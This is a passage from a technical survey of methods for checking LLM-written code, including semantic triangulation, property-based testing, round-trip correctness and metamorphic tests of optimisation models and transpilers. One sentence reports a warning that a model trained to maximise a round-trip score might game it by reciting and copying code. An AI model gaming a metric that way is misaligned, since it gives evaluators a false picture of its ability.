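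Holloway and colleagues also ran each model's tests on the other models' programs and found that bias towards a model's own code did not explain the failure rates. When they inspected the failures by hand, 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions, so a generated property can be correct even when a human-written solution is not.

A failure can also mean that the property itself is wrong. When models working alone wrote the properties, Li and colleagues judged 65% of them correct. To measure how strong the properties were, they inserted artificial faults into 256 functions from four Python packages. Tests written by three models detected between 68% and 72% of the faults.

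Their own system, PROBE, looks for loose properties directly. One model-driven component writes a property, and another tries to write a wrong program that satisfies it. If it succeeds, the first component uses the wrong program to tighten the property. For sorting, this might turn "the output is in order" into "the output is in order and has the same elements as the input". PROBE raised detection to 77–78%, and 95% of its properties were correct. It also found 45 previously unknown bugs in widely used Python libraries, which developers have confirmed.

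In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended such testing to ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23.

A tester looking for bugs can discard weak properties and still succeed with the strong ones. A weak property is a bigger problem when choosing a program for a task like 1999D. If the property is too loose to catch the most common error, every program with that error passes.

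## Why agreement across tasks can raise confidence: the probability argument

A match can still mean that both programs are wrong in corresponding ways, so its value as evidence depends on how often the model makes such pairs of errors. Dai and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model of a code generator to prove that, for exact tasks only and under certain assumptions, a match across two tasks is better evidence than a match between two programs for the same task.

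### The chance that a matching program is correct

Let πᵢ be the probability that a program written for task d falls in equivalence class i, where i runs from 1 to n, and let c be the correct class.

In plurality voting, the witness is a second program for d. Two independent draws both land in class i with probability πᵢ², so they match with total probability Σ πᵢ². Only the matches in class c are correct, which gives

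P( correct | the two programs behave alike ) = π_c² / Σ πᵢ².

In triangulation, the witness is a program for τ(d), and the relation φ pairs each class i with a class σ(i). Suppose for now that the model writes programs for τ(d) with the same probabilities as for d. Then the program lands in class i and its witness in class σ(i) with probability πᵢ π_σ(i), so

P( correct | φ holds ) = π_c π_σ(c) / Σ πᵢ π_σ(i).

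Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule. A match raises confidence in a program if a witness is more likely to match a correct program than a wrong one, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

### A model that confuses two tasks

Suppose the task is to count the primes below n, and the transformed task is to count the primes up to and including n. Suppose also that the model overlooks the difference, so it produces the same four behaviours with the same probabilities for both requests:

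| Behaviour | Probability | Its partner under φ |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the primes below n | 0.20 | Counts the primes up to n |
| Counts the primes up to n | 0.20 | Counts the primes below n |
| Counts 1 and the primes below n | 0.45 | Counts 1 and the primes up to n |
| Counts 1 and the primes up to n | 0.15 | Counts 1 and the primes below n |

The first behaviour is correct for the original task and the second for the transformed one. The other two are wrong for both.

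Two programs for the original task match with probability 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.45² + 0.15² = 0.305. Both are correct with probability 0.04, so a matching program is correct with probability 0.04/0.305, or about 0.13. Under φ, each class has to match its partner instead of itself. The probability of a match falls to 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 2 × (0.45 × 0.15) = 0.215, and the chance of correctness rises to 0.04/0.215, or about 0.19. It rises because the most common error no longer matches itself and passes only when the witness contains a rarer error.

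Even 0.19 is slightly below 0.20, the chance that a program is correct before any check. A correct program finds a matching witness with probability 0.20, whereas a wrong program finds one with average probability 0.33 under voting and 0.22 under triangulation. In both cases, a match is therefore mild evidence that the program is wrong. The theorem guarantees an improvement over plurality voting, but not over having no check at all.

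The size of the improvement depends on how unequal the errors are. Keeping both correct classes at 0.20 and changing only the two errors that count 1 as a prime gives these results:

| Probabilities of the two errors | Chance of correctness after a vote match | Chance of correctness after a φ match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.59 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

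### The rearrangement inequality

The general reason for the improvement is the rearrangement inequality. If we pair the numbers in a list with each other and add up the products, the sum is largest when each number is paired with itself:

Σ πᵢ² ≥ Σ πᵢ π_σ(i).

The proof takes one line of algebra. Because σ only reorders the list, the squares of the reordered numbers have the same sum as the squares of the originals. Expanding (πᵢ − π_σ(i))² and adding over all i then gives

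Σ πᵢ² − Σ πᵢ π_σ(i) = ½ Σ (πᵢ − π_σ(i))².

The right-hand side cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every class has the same probability as its partner. In the prime-counting example, it equals ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09, the difference between 0.305 and 0.215.

When the correct classes for the two tasks have equal probability, the numerator π_c π_σ(c) equals π_c². Triangulation then changes only the denominator, making it smaller, which raises the chance of correctness.

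### The assumptions

Dai and colleagues turn this into a theorem with three assumptions about the model. They call one of them "stochastic parrots", after the phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues used in 2021 for systems that imitate text without understanding it. Writing ⟦d⟧ for the set of acceptable input–output pairs of task d, the assumption is that every d has

- a task d′ with m(· | d) = m(· | d′) but ⟦d⟧ ≠ ⟦d′⟧, and
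- a task d″ with m(· | d) ≠ m(· | d″) and ⟦d⟧ ≠ ⟦d″⟧.

In words, for every task there is a different task for which the model's probabilities are the same, and another for which they differ. Tasks with the same probabilities form a group. The transformation τ in the proof replaces each task with another from its group, so the model's probabilities do not change.

This τ also determines how errors pair up, because a program that is wrong for one task correctly solves some other task. For example, a program that counts 1 and the primes below n correctly solves the task "count 1 and the primes below n". If τ changes that task to "count 1 and the primes up to n", φ pairs the program with one that counts 1 and the primes up to n.

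The "correlated errors" assumption is that some mistakes are more common than others. Formally, πᵢ ≠ πⱼ for any two different classes i and j of wrong programs for a task. A weaker condition is enough for the proof, because the rearrangement inequality is strict if at least one error has a different probability from its partner.

If the correct classes within each group also have equal probability, Dai and colleagues prove that there is a semantic triangulation (τ, φ) for which

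P( p correct | φ(p, q′) ) − P( p correct | p ≡ q )

is positive on average over all tasks. Here p and q are programs for d, and q′ is a program for τ(d).

Requiring equal probabilities is unrealistic, so a second version of the theorem replaces it with a "dissociative hallucination pattern". Let C be the set of classes that are correct for at least one task in a group, and B the set of all other classes. The assumption is that some τ of the kind described above satisfies

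Σ_C (π_c − π_σ(c))² / Σ_C π_c² < Σ_B (π_b − π_σ(b))² / Σ_B π_b².

For agreement to raise confidence, the probabilities of correct programs must change proportionally less between the original and transformed tasks than the probabilities of errors do. The transformation should change which errors are likely without making the task much harder.

Suppose the model counts the primes below n with probability 0.25 and the primes up to n with probability 0.15, and the two errors keep their probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. The left-hand side is about 0.24 and the right-hand side is 0.80, so the condition holds. Averaged over the two tasks, the chance of correctness after a match rises from 0.14 with voting to 0.18 with triangulation. However, it rises from 0.07 to 0.18 for "up to n" and falls from 0.20 to 0.18 for "below n". The theorem guarantees only the average increase, and a user with one task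 to solve cannot tell whether the chance rises or falls for that task.

If the correct classes had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 instead, both sides of the condition would equal 0.80, and the average gain would disappear.

### What the measurements support

To test for correlated errors, Dai and colleagues calculated the entropy of the distribution over wrong classes. They scaled it so that 1 means all the wrong classes are equally likely, and lower values mean that a few errors dominate. The scaled entropy was 0.645 for GPT-4o, 0.569 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.397 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Errors were clearly uneven in all three models, which is when the rearrangement helps.

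All else being equal, more uneven errors should give triangulation a larger advantage over voting. But when Dai and colleagues compared the methods in experiments, the differences were smaller for DeepSeek and Gemini than for GPT-4o, whose errors were the most evenly spread. So other factors must matter too, such as how often the model is right to begin with.

For the dissociative pattern, they estimated both sides of the inequality for three transformations, using three models. In the first, the model writes an ordinary inverse program. In the second, it writes a set-valued inverse, which lists all inputs that produce a given output. The third compares a set-valued inverse with a program that lists all acceptable outputs for a given input. The inequality held in eight of the nine combinations of model and transformation.

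| Transformation | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse | 0.0000 < 0.0141 | 0.0052 < 0.0070 | 0.0000 < 0.7288 |
| Set-valued inverse | 0.0015 < 0.0227 | 0.0136 < 0.0745 | 0.0154 < 0.1028 |
| Listing all outputs | 0.0000 = 0.0000 | 0.0499 < 0.0569 | 0.0071 < 0.0800 |

The exception is uninformative because GPT-4o produced only 16 valid transformations of that kind, each with a single match, so both estimates were zero. Some of the other margins are narrow, particularly for DeepSeek, and the estimates come only from pairs of programs that matched.

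### From the theorem to inverse tasks

The theorem shows that a suitable transformation exists, but the one in its proof swaps tasks that the model cannot distinguish. A model can distinguish a task from its inverse, since it writes an encoder for one and a decoder for the other. The theorem therefore does not cover the transformations that Dai and colleagues use in practice. Accordingly, each of their formal statements about inversion begins with the condition "if τ is dissociative". The Lean proofs do not resolve this, because they cover the relations but not the probabilities.

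We can still use the same reasoning for a model that does notice the change. Let π′ be its probabilities for the transformed task. The chance that a matching program is correct becomes

π_c π′_σ(c) / Σ πᵢ π′_σ(i).

The result depends on the model's mistakes. In the prime-counting example, suppose the model correctly adapts its program to the words "up to n" in the second task but still counts 1 as a prime as often as in the first task. Each class then has the same probability as its partner for the other task, so π′_σ(i) = πᵢ. The formula reduces to the one for plurality voting, and the chance of correctness returns to 0.13. This is consistent with the poor results of off-by-one changes in tests, since such a change helps in the theorem only because the model fails to account for it.

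A model may make different mistakes on an inverse task. Suppose it solves the original task with probability 0.2 and makes one of three errors the other 0.8 of the time. It solves the inverse with probability only 0.1, but makes each of the three corresponding errors with probability 0.02. Its remaining programs for the inverse match none of its programs for the original. If two programs match, the original program is correct with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.016), or about 0.56. Only 3.6% of pairs match, but a match is much stronger evidence of correctness than it is in voting.

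This advantage disappears if the inverse is too hard. With the same errors and a 0.01 chance of solving the inverse, a matching program would be correct with probability 0.11. In practice, the model could not solve the transformed task in 51% of the failures that Dai and colleagues analysed, so the method abstained even though it had a correct program to choose.

Their check of the inequality does not show that the theorem applies in practice. The theorem's algebra requires σ to reorder a single list of probabilities, but a task and its inverse have two different lists. Suppose a model solves both with probability 0.2. On the original it makes two errors, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. On the inverse it makes only one, with probability 0.8, which corresponds to the more common error on the original. The probability of the correct class is the same on both tasks and the error probabilities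 differ a lot, so the inequality holds. But a match across the two tasks gives a 0.09 chance of correctness, compared with 0.11 for voting.

The theorem is best read as an explanation of how triangulation can work, by forcing common errors to match rare ones. Whether inversion does this for a given model and type of task has to be tested experimentally.

### Do current models confuse different tasks?

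Taken literally, the stochastic-parrot assumption implies that a model's average chance of success over all tasks is at most one half. Under the assumption, the model responds to every task with the same distribution as it does to at least one other task. Two different exact tasks cannot have the same correct class, so the model's chances of solving two tasks with the same response distribution add up to at most 1.

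The strongest models of late 2026 solve nearly all of HumanEval. This doesn't strictly contradict the assumption, because the twins could lie outside the benchmark. But a model that solves an exercise 95% of the time would have to fail the twin at least 95% of the time, by writing its usual program for the familiar exercise. Such twins probably exist for some exercises, for example where a small change in the wording reverses a well-known condition, but it is hard to believe that every task has one. The two distributions are also unlikely to be exactly equal, since changing a word usually shifts the probabilities at least slightly.

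A weaker version, in which models sometimes write the program for a neighbouring task, is more plausible. Ron and colleagues found a clear case among coding agents in 2026. Two of the fifteen conditions in their missile-defence specification depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the faulty programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, the circumcircle is larger than the smallest containing circle, whose diameter is the triangle's longest side.

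This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents. But 27 of the 48 accepted programs, including all of those from OpenAI's Codex, never failed in a million tests. Confusion between neighbouring tasks therefore still causes errors, but it depends on the model and the task, whereas the theorem assumes it everywhere.

### The older theory of independently written programs

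Researchers on N-version programming had worked out much of the same mathematics by the 1980s. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when separately written programs would fail independently. They let θ(x) be the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ(x) over all inputs. The chance that two fail together is the average of θ(x)², which equals

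(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

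Small departures from independence can greatly increase the number of programs a majority vote needs. In one of their examples, all programs are right on about 99% of inputs, and the average program fails on 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, it takes seventeen. On inputs where more than half of the programmers would fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong, just as drawing more samples makes plurality voting settle on a dominant error.

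Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) supports this. At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 of a million inputs. Independence would predict about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

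For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results at limited precision. Knight and Leveson traced the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, and did not think the specification had caused any of the faults.

*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the probability that a program from each will both fail on the same input is the average of θ_A(x) θ_B(x) over inputs x. This average equals the product of the two methods' failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods.

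Covariance can be negative. If the second coin lands tails with probability 0.6 when the first has probability 0.4, and vice versa, both land tails with probability 0.24. Two programs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided each is reliable where the other is weak. Diversity helps less when both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and it can do harm when one method is much less reliable than the other.

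Triangulation follows the same logic, with classes of errors in place of inputs. Plurality voting draws twice from one distribution, so the chance that both draws fall in a given error class is the square of that class's probability. Triangulation draws from two distributions, so the square becomes a product of two different probabilities. But a match in triangulation requires more than a joint failure, because the two programs must be wrong in corresponding ways. Two of Knight and Leveson's programs overlooked the same geometric case, yet it caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other. An exact comparison would have put these programs in different classes, but a tester with only a couple of dozen inputs would probably not have noticed the difference.

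Methods that really differ are hard to find. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Among pairs from the same agent system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 55% both for pairs from different systems (87 of 158) and for pairs in different programming languages. Changing the agent system or the language reduced the overlap only a little, because both programs could still use the same algorithm.

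An inverse task gives the model more reason to change that choice, since the program has to compute something else. But the model can still base its answer on the original algorithm, for example by trying candidate inputs until a forward solution returns the right output. In 17% of the failures Dai and colleagues analysed, the original program and its witness had matching errors, often because the model had used a forward solution as part of the inverse.

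## Other sources of relations: round trips and the mathematics of a domain

Inversion, in which a second program recovers inputs from outputs, does not suit every task. Dai and colleagues expect it to work poorly on optimisation problems, because a suboptimal answer is hard to invert correctly. Yes-or-no tasks are also difficult, because the inputs that give the answer "yes" may be too numerous for a program to list. They suggest developing methods for particular domains. Researchers have also found related tasks by having a model describe a program and rewrite it, applying theorems about optimisation, or editing a program before translating it.

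### Round trips through a description

A round trip can also go through a description in ordinary language instead of an inverse program. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used this idea to score language models without written task descriptions:

1. The model describes a piece of human-written code in at most 128 characters.
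2. A comment containing the description replaces the code.
3. The same model writes new code from the comment and the surrounding file.
4. The project's existing tests run on the result.

Let x be the original code, M(x) the model's distribution over descriptions of x, and M⁻¹(y) its distribution over programs written from description y. The round-trip correctness of x is

RTC(x) = E_{y∼M(x)} E_{x̂∼M⁻¹(y)} [ sim(x̂, x) ],

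where E denotes an average and sim(x̂, x) measures whether the new code x̂ is equivalent to x. Here sim is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Allamanis and colleagues estimated the average from three descriptions, with one program for each.

Across seven models, this round-trip score correlated strongly with pass@1, the chance that a single generated program passes a benchmark's tests. The correlation was 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks, so the method seems useful for ranking models on code that no benchmark covers. The round-trip scores were much lower than pass@1, however. DeepSeekCoder-33B, for example, solved 75.6% of HumanEval from the original prompts but 40.2% from its own descriptions, partly because the original prompts include worked examples.

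It is less useful for judging a particular program, because it assumes the original code is correct. If that code has a bug, a faithful description will include it. For example, the common wrong program for problem 1999D replaces question marks with the letters of t, starting from the first. Code written from an accurate description of this program would repeat the error, and the round trip would succeed. To catch the bug, someone would have to compare the description with the original request.

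A round trip can also succeed with a useless description if the surrounding code makes the missing piece obvious. Allamanis and colleagues measure how much the description helps with the "forward lift", the round-trip score minus the score when the comment says only "TODO: Implement." Google's Gemini Nano 2 scored 18.9% on HumanEval with a lift of 3.7 points, so it would have scored about 15% without any description. The lift for PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, was slightly negative.

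A round trip can also succeed trivially if the description just repeats the code and the model copies it back. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely with ordinary training but warn that it could happen if developers trained a model to maximise the score.

A weak comparison causes a similar problem. About 40% of the code pieces they sampled from open-source projects could be removed without changing any test result, so any replacement that left the rest of the program working would have passed. They excluded these pieces. In a separate experiment on code edits, Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of edits exactly and Nano 2 reproduced 5.2%. The two models' scores on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, were nearly equal at 73.7% and 72.3%, because most of the code stays the same in an edit.

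### Scoring descriptions, and what a failed trip means

*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses round trips to judge summaries of code. A model rewrites a function from its summary and signature, and an automatic tool generates inputs for both versions. The summary's correctness score is the share of inputs on which the two versions' outputs match, so the method needs no existing tests.

To validate the score, Dristi and Dwyer labelled pairs of summaries and kept the 84 pairs where they agreed on which was more correct. SONAR gave the preferred summary a higher score in 96% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the summaries by reading them, did so in 60% and 51%. The score also correlated at 0.41 with success at translating the function into Java from its summary. However, the score does not correct for what a model could write from the function's signature alone,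 so a revealing function name could inflate it.

SONAR has a separate "abstraction" score that helps detect summaries that recite the code. Three models each write three programs from the summary, keeping any implementation details it gives. If the summary recites the code, the nine programs will be very similar and the summary will score low. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries had a high average correctness of 0.88, but they often listed the code's steps one by one and reused its names. A high correctness score can therefore come from copying the code as well as from understanding what it is for.

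*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests round trips within program execution and requires an exact one-to-one correspondence, whereas Allamanis and colleagues accept any equivalent code. Letting models revise their answers brought little improvement after the first revision.

A failed round trip is weak evidence against the original program, since the description may have lost a detail. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. In one example, a function adds a space before a comment unless the comment starts with certain punctuation marks. The description leaves out which marks, so the rewritten function checks for different ones.

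They had GPT-4o-mini produce ten rewrites of each of 40 methods from real Python projects. Even when they asked for precise descriptions, 65.5% of the rewrites ran but behaved differently from the original in tests, and another 32.75% failed with runtime errors. The other 2% were indistinguishable from the original. These rates probably overstate the problem for self-contained functions, because the methods depended on project code that the model did not see when rewriting them.

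Hamidi and colleagues used the failures as realistic faulty programs for choosing tests. When they could select only four tests, those chosen with round-trip variants found about 4.3 times as many real faults as those chosen with conventional artificial faults. With larger budgets, the tests chosen with conventional faults did better, eventually finding 74.5% of the real faults, compared with 44.6% for those chosen with round-trip variants.

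### Why loosening a limit cannot make the best plan worse

An optimisation model describes a decision mathematically, as quantities to choose, constraints they must satisfy, and an objective to minimise or maximise. Language models can translate a word problem into such a model, and a program called a solver then finds the best plan. If the translation is wrong, the solver may still return a plausible answer, but to a different problem.

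*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) checks these translations by changing numbers in the problem and solving the model again. The text states each number's role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and optimisation theory determines how the optimal value can change when that number does.

Suppose a firm must deliver at least 100 crates. A van trip carries 10 crates and costs $30, and a truck trip carries 20 and costs $50. At most four truck trips are available. With v van trips and t truck trips, the correct model is

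minimise 30v + 50t, subject to 10v + 20t ≥ 100, t ≤ 4 and v, t ≥ 0.

Trucks are cheaper per crate, so the best plan uses four truck trips and two van trips and costs $260. Now suppose a language model reverses the truck limit and writes t ≥ 4. Changing the limit gives these results:

| Limit on truck trips | Lowest cost in the correct model | Lowest cost in the reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $260 | $250 |
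| 5 | $250 | $250 |
| 6 | $250 | $300 |

Allowing more truck trips should never raise the lowest cost, because the firm can still use its old plan. In the reversed model, raising the limit from four to six increases the cost from $250 to $300, so the tester can tell that the model is wrong without knowing that the correct answer is $260. The size of the change matters, though, because raising the limit only to five would not have revealed the error.

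To prove this in general, let F(b) be the set of plans allowed when a capacity is b. If b′ ≥ b, every plan that uses at most b also uses at most b′, so F(b) is contained in F(b′). The minimum cost over the larger set cannot exceed the minimum over the smaller one. The argument also works when the quantities must be whole numbers.

But a model that leaves out the truck limit also passes, because its lowest cost is always $250. The relation rules out a worse value but allows the value to stay the same, so detecting a missing constraint takes a different test.

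### A battery of tests and its limits

Li and Hai combine several relations into a battery. The main ones are these:

| Change to the problem | Required response |
|---|---|
| Raise a capacity | The best value does not get worse |
| Raise a requirement, or a cost when minimising | The best value does not get better |
| Move a limit down and up by equal amounts | The original minimum cost is at most the average of the two new ones |
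| Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement very high | No plan is possible, if a trusted formulation shows this |
| Make an activity extremely expensive | The best value equals the value with the activity forbidden |
| Set every requirement to zero in a pure cost problem | The minimum cost is zero |
| Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable activities | The best value does not change |

The averaging rule comes from duality, which expresses the minimum cost of a linear problem as the largest of several linear functions of its limits. Such a function is convex, so its value at a midpoint never exceeds the average of its values at the ends. Whole-number restrictions can break this rule, so the test drops them. The swap rule comes from symmetry, since swapping all the numbers of two activities with the same role is equivalent to renaming the activities.

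The proofs matter because a plausible rule can be false. For example, removing the reward for an activity is not always equivalent to forbidding it, since an unrewarded activity may still be worthwhile if it makes a rewarded one possible. Li and Hai prove that the two changes can give different results in correct maximisation models, so the battery does not use this rule.

Li and Hai tested the battery on 326 correct models from the NL4OPT benchmark and 6,947 versions with one inserted change. It flagged none of the correct models. An earlier method, ReLoop, cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags a possible missing constraint if the objective changes by less than 5%. Li and Hai's version of that test flagged 54.9% of the correct models. They prove that no choice of threshold avoids these false alarms without making the test useless, because cutting an abundant resource may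 leave the best plan unchanged.

Detection depended heavily on whether a trusted formulation of the problem was available:

| Inserted change | Detected with a trusted formulation | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
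| Missing term in the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% |

Overall detection fell from 44.5% to 29.2% without the trusted formulation. The lower figure applies to a user without an oracle, since a trusted formulation is already a correct model of the problem. The battery cannot detect missing constraints in this setting because it uses only the generated model's own structure, which does not show that a constraint is absent.

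The tests can still reveal errors that comparing answers would miss. Among 5,545 versions with errors of types that are detectable according to the theory, 1,321 gave the correct optimal value on the original numbers. With a trusted formulation, the tests detected 40.4% of these.

Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect some changes. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number makes the reported cost wrong but never changes which plan is best. The tests also miss an extra constraint if it has no effect on any version of the problem they try.

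Unit errors are more worrying because, without a trusted formulation, changing one number at a time cannot expose them. If a model mistakenly multiplies one capacity by ten, raising that capacity still loosens the constraint, and setting it to zero still gives zero. Swapping the numbers of two interchangeable activities can expose the error, because the factor of ten then applies to a different number.

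The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the roles are read correctly. Li and Hai had a language model extract them from the text. They tested the battery on optimization models that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, generated for NL4OPT problems. Of the 562 that gave the correct value, the battery flagged 155. Inspection found real defects in about 23% of the flagged models. The other flags came from misread roles or labels, such as treating a rate per unit as a capacity.

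A more cautious version skips a test when the extracted role conflicts with the way the generated model uses the number. It flagged only 13 models with correct values, and the share of flagged models that had wrong values rose from 62.7% to 92.0%. But it detected only 15.9% of the models with wrong values, down from 27.6%. It also cannot help when the extraction and the generated model misread the text in the same way, because the two then agree.

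The battery barely helped in choosing among eight generated models. Filtering with the cautious version before a majority vote raised accuracy on NL4OPT from 39.3% to 41.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Editing a program and checking its translation

A transpiler translates source code from one language into another. Papaleo, Guglielmo and Denaro (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs*, tested a conventional transpiler written in Java, with no language model involved. It translates control programs for industrial plants from a specialised language into C. Running the C code may require special hardware or simulators, so the researchers compared the text of the translations instead.

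Their example is a traffic light whose source code lists the states Red, Green and Yellow in that order. A faulty transpiler reverses the list, so the light turns from red to yellow instead of green. Rewriting the source program without changing its meaning does not expose the fault, because the transpiler reverses the list in every version, so all the translations behave alike. Similarly, rewording a task description does not expose a model's mistake if the model repeats it for each wording.

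Papaleo and colleagues instead make a small change that should alter the translation in a known way. If they add a new state before Red, it should also come first in the C code, numbered 0. The faulty transpiler puts it last, numbered 3. They call the required relation mutation consistency. Each relation specifies an edit and which parts of the translation must stay the same or change.

They wrote nine relations using the language's grammar and the transpiler's documented requirements. They then inserted faults by forcing branches in the transpiler to go one way, and ran ten sessions of up to 12 hours. In each session, the relations exposed between 6 and 43 faults that had produced wrong translations without a crash. Crashes exposed another 5 to 16. Without the relations, the tool found about as many crashes but none of the silent faults, and ran hardly any faster.

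Most inserted faults remained undetected. In the most successful session, the relations exposed 43 of 714 faults and crashes exposed 14. These counts understate what the method could do with more testing, because each session tried most faults only once and some faults may not have affected the translation. But the nine relations cover only declarations, such as lists of states and configuration settings. Outside the edited part, the method checks only that the two translations match. If the transpiler always translated "state is Red" as "state is not Red", both translations would contain the error and the check would pass.

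Comparing text works here because a conventional transpiler normally translates unchanged code the same way each time. A language model may use different names or arrange the code differently, so testers need to compare behaviour. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, compare behaviour for models that translate scientific programs from CUDA, a system for programming NVIDIA's graphics processors, to OpenMP, which runs on a wider range of hardware. They edit the source without changing its meaning, have a model translate it, and run the original and the translation on the same inputs. This method uses the original program as an oracle, but someone generating code from a description has no such program.

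In one case, Ludwig and colleagues added two unused variables to a simulation of neurons. The model removed them in its translation, but also removed the next line, which counts down the time before a neuron can fire again. The translation passed on three sets of inputs from the original developers, then failed on two that Ludwig's team generated automatically. One of these simulated only a single time step, which was enough to expose the error.

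### How far to trust each relation

In a round trip, the model both describes the program and rewrites it, so a correct program is not guaranteed to come back correct. Li and Hai's relations are proven, but applying them requires reading the problem correctly. The transpiler relations depend on engineers' understanding of what each edit should do, which the engineers can check against the documentation. A failure is therefore strong evidence of an error when the relation is proven and the problem was read correctly, and much weaker evidence when a model had to describe the program first.

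A pass is weaker evidence, because a rule such as "more capacity cannot raise the cost" is not bijection-inducing. The correct delivery model passes, but so do the model with no truck limit and one that allows ten times too many truck trips.

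## What agreement does not show: shared mistakes, recall and generalisation

A check across two tasks can go wrong by accepting a wrong program, or by rejecting every program when the sample contains a correct one. Dai and colleagues sorted their tool's failures by cause:

| Failure | Cause | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program selected | The two programs had matching errors | 17% |
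| Wrong program selected | The test inputs did not expose the error | 15% |
| Wrong program selected | The transformed description was faulty | 2% |
| Correct program missed | The model did not solve the transformed task | 51% |
| Correct program missed | The transformed description was faulty | 15% |

About two-thirds of the failures were missed selections, which leave the user without a program but do not mislead anyone. The figures are shares of failures, not of tasks, so they do not show how often a selected program is wrong.

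Better test inputs could have prevented at most 15 of every 34 wrong selections. No amount of testing can detect matching errors, because the two wrong programs satisfy the required relation.

A faulty description can make the check reject a correct program or accept a wrong one. Suppose a task gives a log of people entering and leaving a shop, and asks for the maximum number inside at any time. If three people enter, two leave and one enters, the answer is 3. The inverse task might drop "at any time" and ask which logs leave a given number inside at the end. That number is 2 for this log, so the check rejects a correct program, which returns 3. If the original program also counts only the people inside at the end, it returns 2 and passes. A wrong program must share the description's mistake to pass, which may be why faulty descriptions caused many more missed selections than wrong selections.

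The model's description of an inverse task for problem 1999D came close to this fault. The intended task was to list, for a given s, every string t for which no replacement of the question marks works. The generated description instead refers to replacing each question mark so that t is not a subsequence. For s = "a?", replacing "?" with "c" gives "ac", which does not contain "ab", so a literal reader would wrongly list "ab", even though replacing "?" with "b" works. The model's program used the intended meaning anyway, perhaps because the description also mentions the output "NO".

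### An inverse that contains the original program

Matching errors arose mainly when the model solved the inverse task by searching for inputs with a forward solution. Suppose p is the original program and q is a set-valued inverse, which lists the inputs that produce a given output. The check requires that every input i appears in q(p(i)), that all inputs in that list give the same output under p, and that lists for different outputs never overlap. The following squaring program is wrong at −2, and its inverse calls it:

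```python
def square(x):
    return -4 if x == -2 else x * x

def inverse(o):
    return {x for x in range(-100, 101) if square(x) == o}
```

| Input | Output of the faulty program | Inputs listed by this inverse | Inputs listed by a correct inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −2 | none |
| −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2, 2 |

The inverse in the code passes on every input in its range. A correct inverse would expose the error at −2, because its list for −4 does not include −2. It would also expose the error at 2, because its list for 4 includes −2, for which the faulty program does not return 4.

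The same thing happens however wrong p is. If q(o) lists exactly the inputs for which p returns o, then i is always in q(p(i)), and p returns the same output for every other input in that list. No input can appear in the lists for two different outputs, because p returns only one output for it.

In practice, the model writes the two programs separately, so the inverse q contains its own forward solution r instead of calling p. For an output o, q lists the inputs i with r(i) = o. An input i therefore appears in q(p(i)) exactly when r(i) = p(i), and the pair passes exactly when r and p are equivalent. Plurality voting already relies on this comparison, so changing the task adds nothing.

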